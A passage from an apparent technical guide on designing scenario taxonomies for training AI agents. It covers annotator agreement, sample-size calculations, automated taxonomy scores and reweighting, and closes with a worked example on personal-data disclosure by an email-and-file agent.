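Brown and colleagues then compared the two sets of senses on the same sentences for 40 verbs. Average agreement was 91% with the grouped senses and about 56% with WordNet's. To test whether WordNet's long lists caused the lower agreement, they gave some annotators only the closely related WordNet senses, which cut the average list from 14.6 senses to 5.6. Agreement was 53% with the short lists and 59% with the full ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

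The narrow senses caused the trouble, and the length of the list had no detectable effect. If the same is true of risks, labelling one level of the tree at a time will save reading but won't help people distinguish two nearly identical leaves. The builder would have to merge those leaves or define them better.

A builder who copies the procedure should use a larger sample for important divisions. If two annotators' true agreement rate is 85%, they still have about a 22% chance of agreeing on at least 45 out of 50 cases. The builder should also measure kappa, because merging can't lower raw agreement. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Ng, Lim and Foo merged senses automatically until kappa reached 80%. But they calculated kappa from the same annotations they had used to choose the merges, so new annotators might have agreed less.

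Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. In a later paper also called *OntoNotes*, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) developed a way to search the collection for cases where annotators had agreed on the wrong sense.

This rule is mainly for annotation and output labels. The builder can still generate scenarios from two leaves that people confuse if each produces useful ones the other doesn't.

### Dividing where the agent fails

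A builder might instead add a level only if its scenarios expose more failures. Rashid and colleagues tested NodeSyn's third level this way, with a one-sided comparison of two failure rates. Suppose a builder wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%, roughly what they found for medical advice, at the 5% significance level. Each arm of the comparison needs

n = [1.645 × √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725) + 0.842 × √(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² / 0.05² ≈ 985

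independent scenarios. Here 0.275 is the average of the two rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

One comparison therefore takes about 1,970 scenarios, and testing 20 separate divisions would take 39,400. With only 40 scenarios per arm, the builder would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if the failure rate rose from 25% to about 52%. The test is practical for a whole level, where scenarios from many branches can be pooled, but rarely for a single leaf.

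Ambiguous instructions and faulty scoring rules also raise the failure rate, so someone should read a sample of the failures before adding the level.

Finding an agent's weak spots takes fewer scenarios than measuring a small difference between two levels. Zeng and colleagues use a binomial test to compare the success rate at each node of their tree with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 80% and an agent succeeds in 26 of a category's 40 scenarios, the category is probably a weak spot, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would do this badly only about 2% of the time.

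One way to decide is to report a node as a weakness if its score falls significantly below a threshold and so do the scores of all its children that have enough test questions. If only some children fall below, the search continues down the tree. This is a sensible rule for depth, because an agent needs practice with a whole category only if it fails throughout, and otherwise just with the parts where it fails. A category's average can hide large differences between those parts. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

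Zeng and colleagues also generated training data for the weaknesses they found. On the mathematics benchmark, this data improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as the same amount of data for general "mathematical reasoning". It also did better than data guided by weaknesses from a single-level list of skills. This is encouraging for uneven depth, though the two methods differ in more than depth, and the tasks were mathematics and coding.

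The researchers don't correct for the number of tests. If an agent performs exactly at the threshold everywhere, 20 tests at the 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm on average. A builder can use a stricter significance level or confirm each weak spot with new scenarios before dividing it.

### Automated scores for a whole tree

TaxCE calculates three scores, each out of 100, and keeps revising its taxonomy until all three are high enough. It uses pieces of customer feedback as a reference, and a scenario tree could use descriptions of real incidents instead.

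Exclusivity measures how distinct the n leaves are. It averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of leaf embeddings:

exclusivity = 100 × (1 − average similarity between two leaves)

Exhaustivity is the percentage of reference items whose similarity to at least one leaf is 0.65 or more. Granularity measures how closely the leaves match the items:

granularity = 100 × average, over all items, of the similarity to the closest leaf

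The leaf "privacy" might be close enough to a report about a forwarded lease to count as covering it, but the leaf "forwarding a whole thread" should match the report better and raise granularity.

Mukku and colleagues require scores of at least 83 for exclusivity, 75 for exhaustivity and 74 for granularity. If exclusivity is too low, their system groups the material more broadly. If exhaustivity or granularity is too low, it divides the material more finely or merges less. Going from cautious to aggressive merging raised exclusivity from about 77 to 90 but lowered exhaustivity from about 80 to 68.

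Exclusivity has to provide the limit on dividing, because adding a leaf never lowers exhaustivity or granularity. A tree with a separate leaf for every incident would score 100 on both. But in a large tree, exclusivity barely changes when sibling leaves become more alike. TaxCE's taxonomy of product reviews has about 1,800 leaves in some 120 middle categories. With 15 leaves in each, only 0.8% of all pairs of leaves are siblings, so if the similarity between every pair of siblings rose by 0.5, exclusivity would fall by just 0.4 points. A builder should therefore calculate exclusivity separately for each set of siblings, where overlap is most likely.

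The thresholds also depend on the embedding model, so a builder can't simply copy 83, 75 and 74. Mukku and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't choose the best depth automatically.

Kargupta and colleagues have a language model judge whether each child category is more specific than its parent and whether siblings are equally specific. A human evaluator agreed with the model on 90% of 30 paths through the tree, but on only 70% of ten sets of siblings. These judgements could help find a leaf that is much broader than its neighbours, but they don't show whether the leaf is worth including.

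### Uneven depth and reweighting

The test results differ between branches, so a good tree will usually be deeper in some branches than in others. Dividing further makes sense where a mistake could do severe harm or the agent still fails, as does merging sibling categories where the agent should do the same thing in each and performs about equally well.

If the builder generates the same number of scenarios for every leaf, risk areas that are divided further get more scenarios than the others. In the earlier example of five risk areas, privacy has 125 leaves and each of the other four has five, so privacy would get 86% of the dataset. Opir's prompts are spread unevenly across harms for the same reason.

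To correct this, the builder chooses a target share w for each branch and divides it among that branch's leaves. If the branch has L leaves, each leaf's share of the dataset is

w / L

A 20% target for each area means 1,200 of the 6,000 scenarios. That gives each privacy leaf nine or ten scenarios and each leaf in the other areas 240. Nine or ten may be too few for a privacy leaf, and 240 may be more than a broader leaf can hold without repetition. The builder could raise privacy's target to 40%, which gives about 19 scenarios per leaf, or merge some of the privacy leaves.

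Privacy may deserve more than an equal share, for example because the harm is severe or the failure rate is high. But the builder should choose that share deliberately, so that adding a leaf doesn't change it by accident. Simula makes this fairly easy, because it lets users weight the combinations of trees from which it samples.

If the scenarios already exist, the builder can correct the balance during training by multiplying each example's training penalty by

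target share of its branch / actual share of its branch

With equal targets in the same example, the weight is about 0.23 for privacy and 5.8 for the other areas. Like upsampling, weighting is a weaker remedy than generating the right number of scenarios for each area.

### Varying details inside a leaf

Many differences between scenarios don't need their own level. A user at a law firm or a school may ask the agent, politely or in a hurry, to send a lease or an invoice. If the right action stays the same, the builder can choose these details at random for each scenario. TreeSynth does something similar when a criterion has too many values, and HaloGuard varies the form of a prompt within each subcategory.

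Five document types, six workplaces and four styles of request make 120 combinations. Adding them to the taxonomy as extra levels would split every leaf into 120, many with few scenarios. If they are details of each scenario instead, the number of leaves stays the same and each scenario can still have a different combination. Simula's training results also favour varying the instructions, since deeper categories helped on every task only when the pipeline varied the instructions too.

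A tool should become its own category if it changes what the agent has to do. An email program and a messaging app may be interchangeable in a scenario about attachments, but an agent that can recall a message after sending it may need a different lesson from one that can't.

Choosing details at random may miss rare combinations and will produce some that make no sense, such as a school that keeps its pupils' stock portfolios. If a particular value matters, the builder can set a quota for it without creating a new leaf.

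### A worked branch

Suppose a builder is training an agent with email and file tools and has a budget of 2,000 scenarios for one branch, the disclosure of personal data. The pilot results below are invented.

The builder is considering three levels:

1. How the disclosure happens. Someone makes an improper request, the agent sends too much, or the agent picks the wrong recipient.
2. The specific mistake. Improper requests come from impostors or from colleagues without permission. The agent sends too much by sharing a whole thread, a whole folder, or a file with hidden content such as concealed spreadsheet columns. The wrong recipient is a namesake or a mailing list that includes outsiders.
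3. The type of document, which is a lease, an invoice, a payslip, a medical letter or a CV.

These levels have 3, 7 and 35 categories, which would average 667, 286 and 57 scenarios each. All three averages meet the builder's minimum of 40 scenarios per leaf. But the third level has too few distinct situations in at least one leaf, "whole thread, lease", where a pilot of 60 scenarios contains only 12 distinct situations, three of which appeared once.

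The builder next writes 40 pilot scenarios for each first- and second-level category. For each proposed division, they swap the scoring rules, compare the embedding distances, and have two people sort 50 scenarios into the proposed subcategories.

| Proposed division | Verdicts wrong after swapping rules | Distance between children | Distance within parent | Labelling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
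| The branch, by how disclosure happens | 68% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 96% |
| Impostor or colleague | 10% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 88% |
| Whole thread or whole folder | 5% | 0.37 | 0.31 | 78% |
| Hidden content or the other two | 55% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 94% |
| Namesake or mailing list | 45% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 92% |
| Any second-level category, by document | 2% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 98% |

The builder starts with the test of right behaviour, which requires at least 20% of verdicts to change. The division of the whole branch passes, and so do the divisions for hidden content and for the wrong recipient. Hidden content needs its own scoring rule because an agent could send exactly the file the user named and still disclose everybody's salary. All three divisions also pass the distance and labelling tests.

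The division between impostors and colleagues fails every test, so the builder merges them and varies who makes the request. The builder also varies the document within each leaf instead of dividing by it, because the agent should nearly always do the same thing whichever document is involved. This problem is easier to miss, since the scenarios differ in their embeddings and the labellers hardly ever disagree.

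The last step is to see where the current agent fails. Comparing two whole levels would take 1,970 scenarios, almost the entire budget. A project with ten branches of this size could spread those scenarios across them, with about 100 per branch in each arm. For this branch alone, the builder checks the 40 pilot scenarios in each second-level category against a maximum failure rate of 20%. The agent fails 18 times with whole folders and 22 times with hidden content, both far more than chance would explain if the true rate were 20%. It fails six times with whole threads and between three and ten times in each of the other categories.

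Two rules conflict on whether threads and folders should be separate leaves. The agent fails much more often with folders, which is a reason to separate them, but the right behaviour is the same for both and labellers often confuse them. The builder can decide by asking whether the agent needs to learn a different behaviour or practise the same one more. Here it needs more practice, so the builder keeps a single leaf with one scoring rule and one label, and sets a 70% quota for folders. If the agent had to ask permission before sharing a folder but not before forwarding a thread, separate leaves would be better.

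The finished tree has five leaves, one for improper requests and two for each of the other two areas. Generating 400 scenarios per leaf would give improper requests half as many as either of the other areas, simply because it has fewer leaves. The builder instead chooses shares of 20% for improper requests, 30% for the wrong recipient, and 50% for sending too much, where the agent is weakest.

| Leaf | Level | Scenarios | Details to vary |
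|---|---|---|---|
| Improper request | 1 | 400 | Impostor or colleague, document, workplace |
| Whole thread or folder | 2 | 500 (350 with folders) | Document, workplace, style of request |
| Hidden content in a file | 2 | 500 | Type of file, document, workplace |
| Namesake | 2 | 300 | Document, workplace, style of request |
| Mailing list with outsiders | 2 | 300 | Document, size of list, workplace |

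Each total includes benign counterparts, such as a scenario in which the user does want to share the whole folder. The pilot scenarios can count towards the totals if they pass the usual checks. While generating the rest, the builder should keep estimating how many scenarios are new, and move part of a leaf's quota elsewhere if that leaf stops producing new ones.

After training, the builder can test the agent on new scenarios from the seven original second-level categories. If the agent still fails with folders but not with threads, the shared lesson isn't generalizing, and the builder should reconsider the merge.
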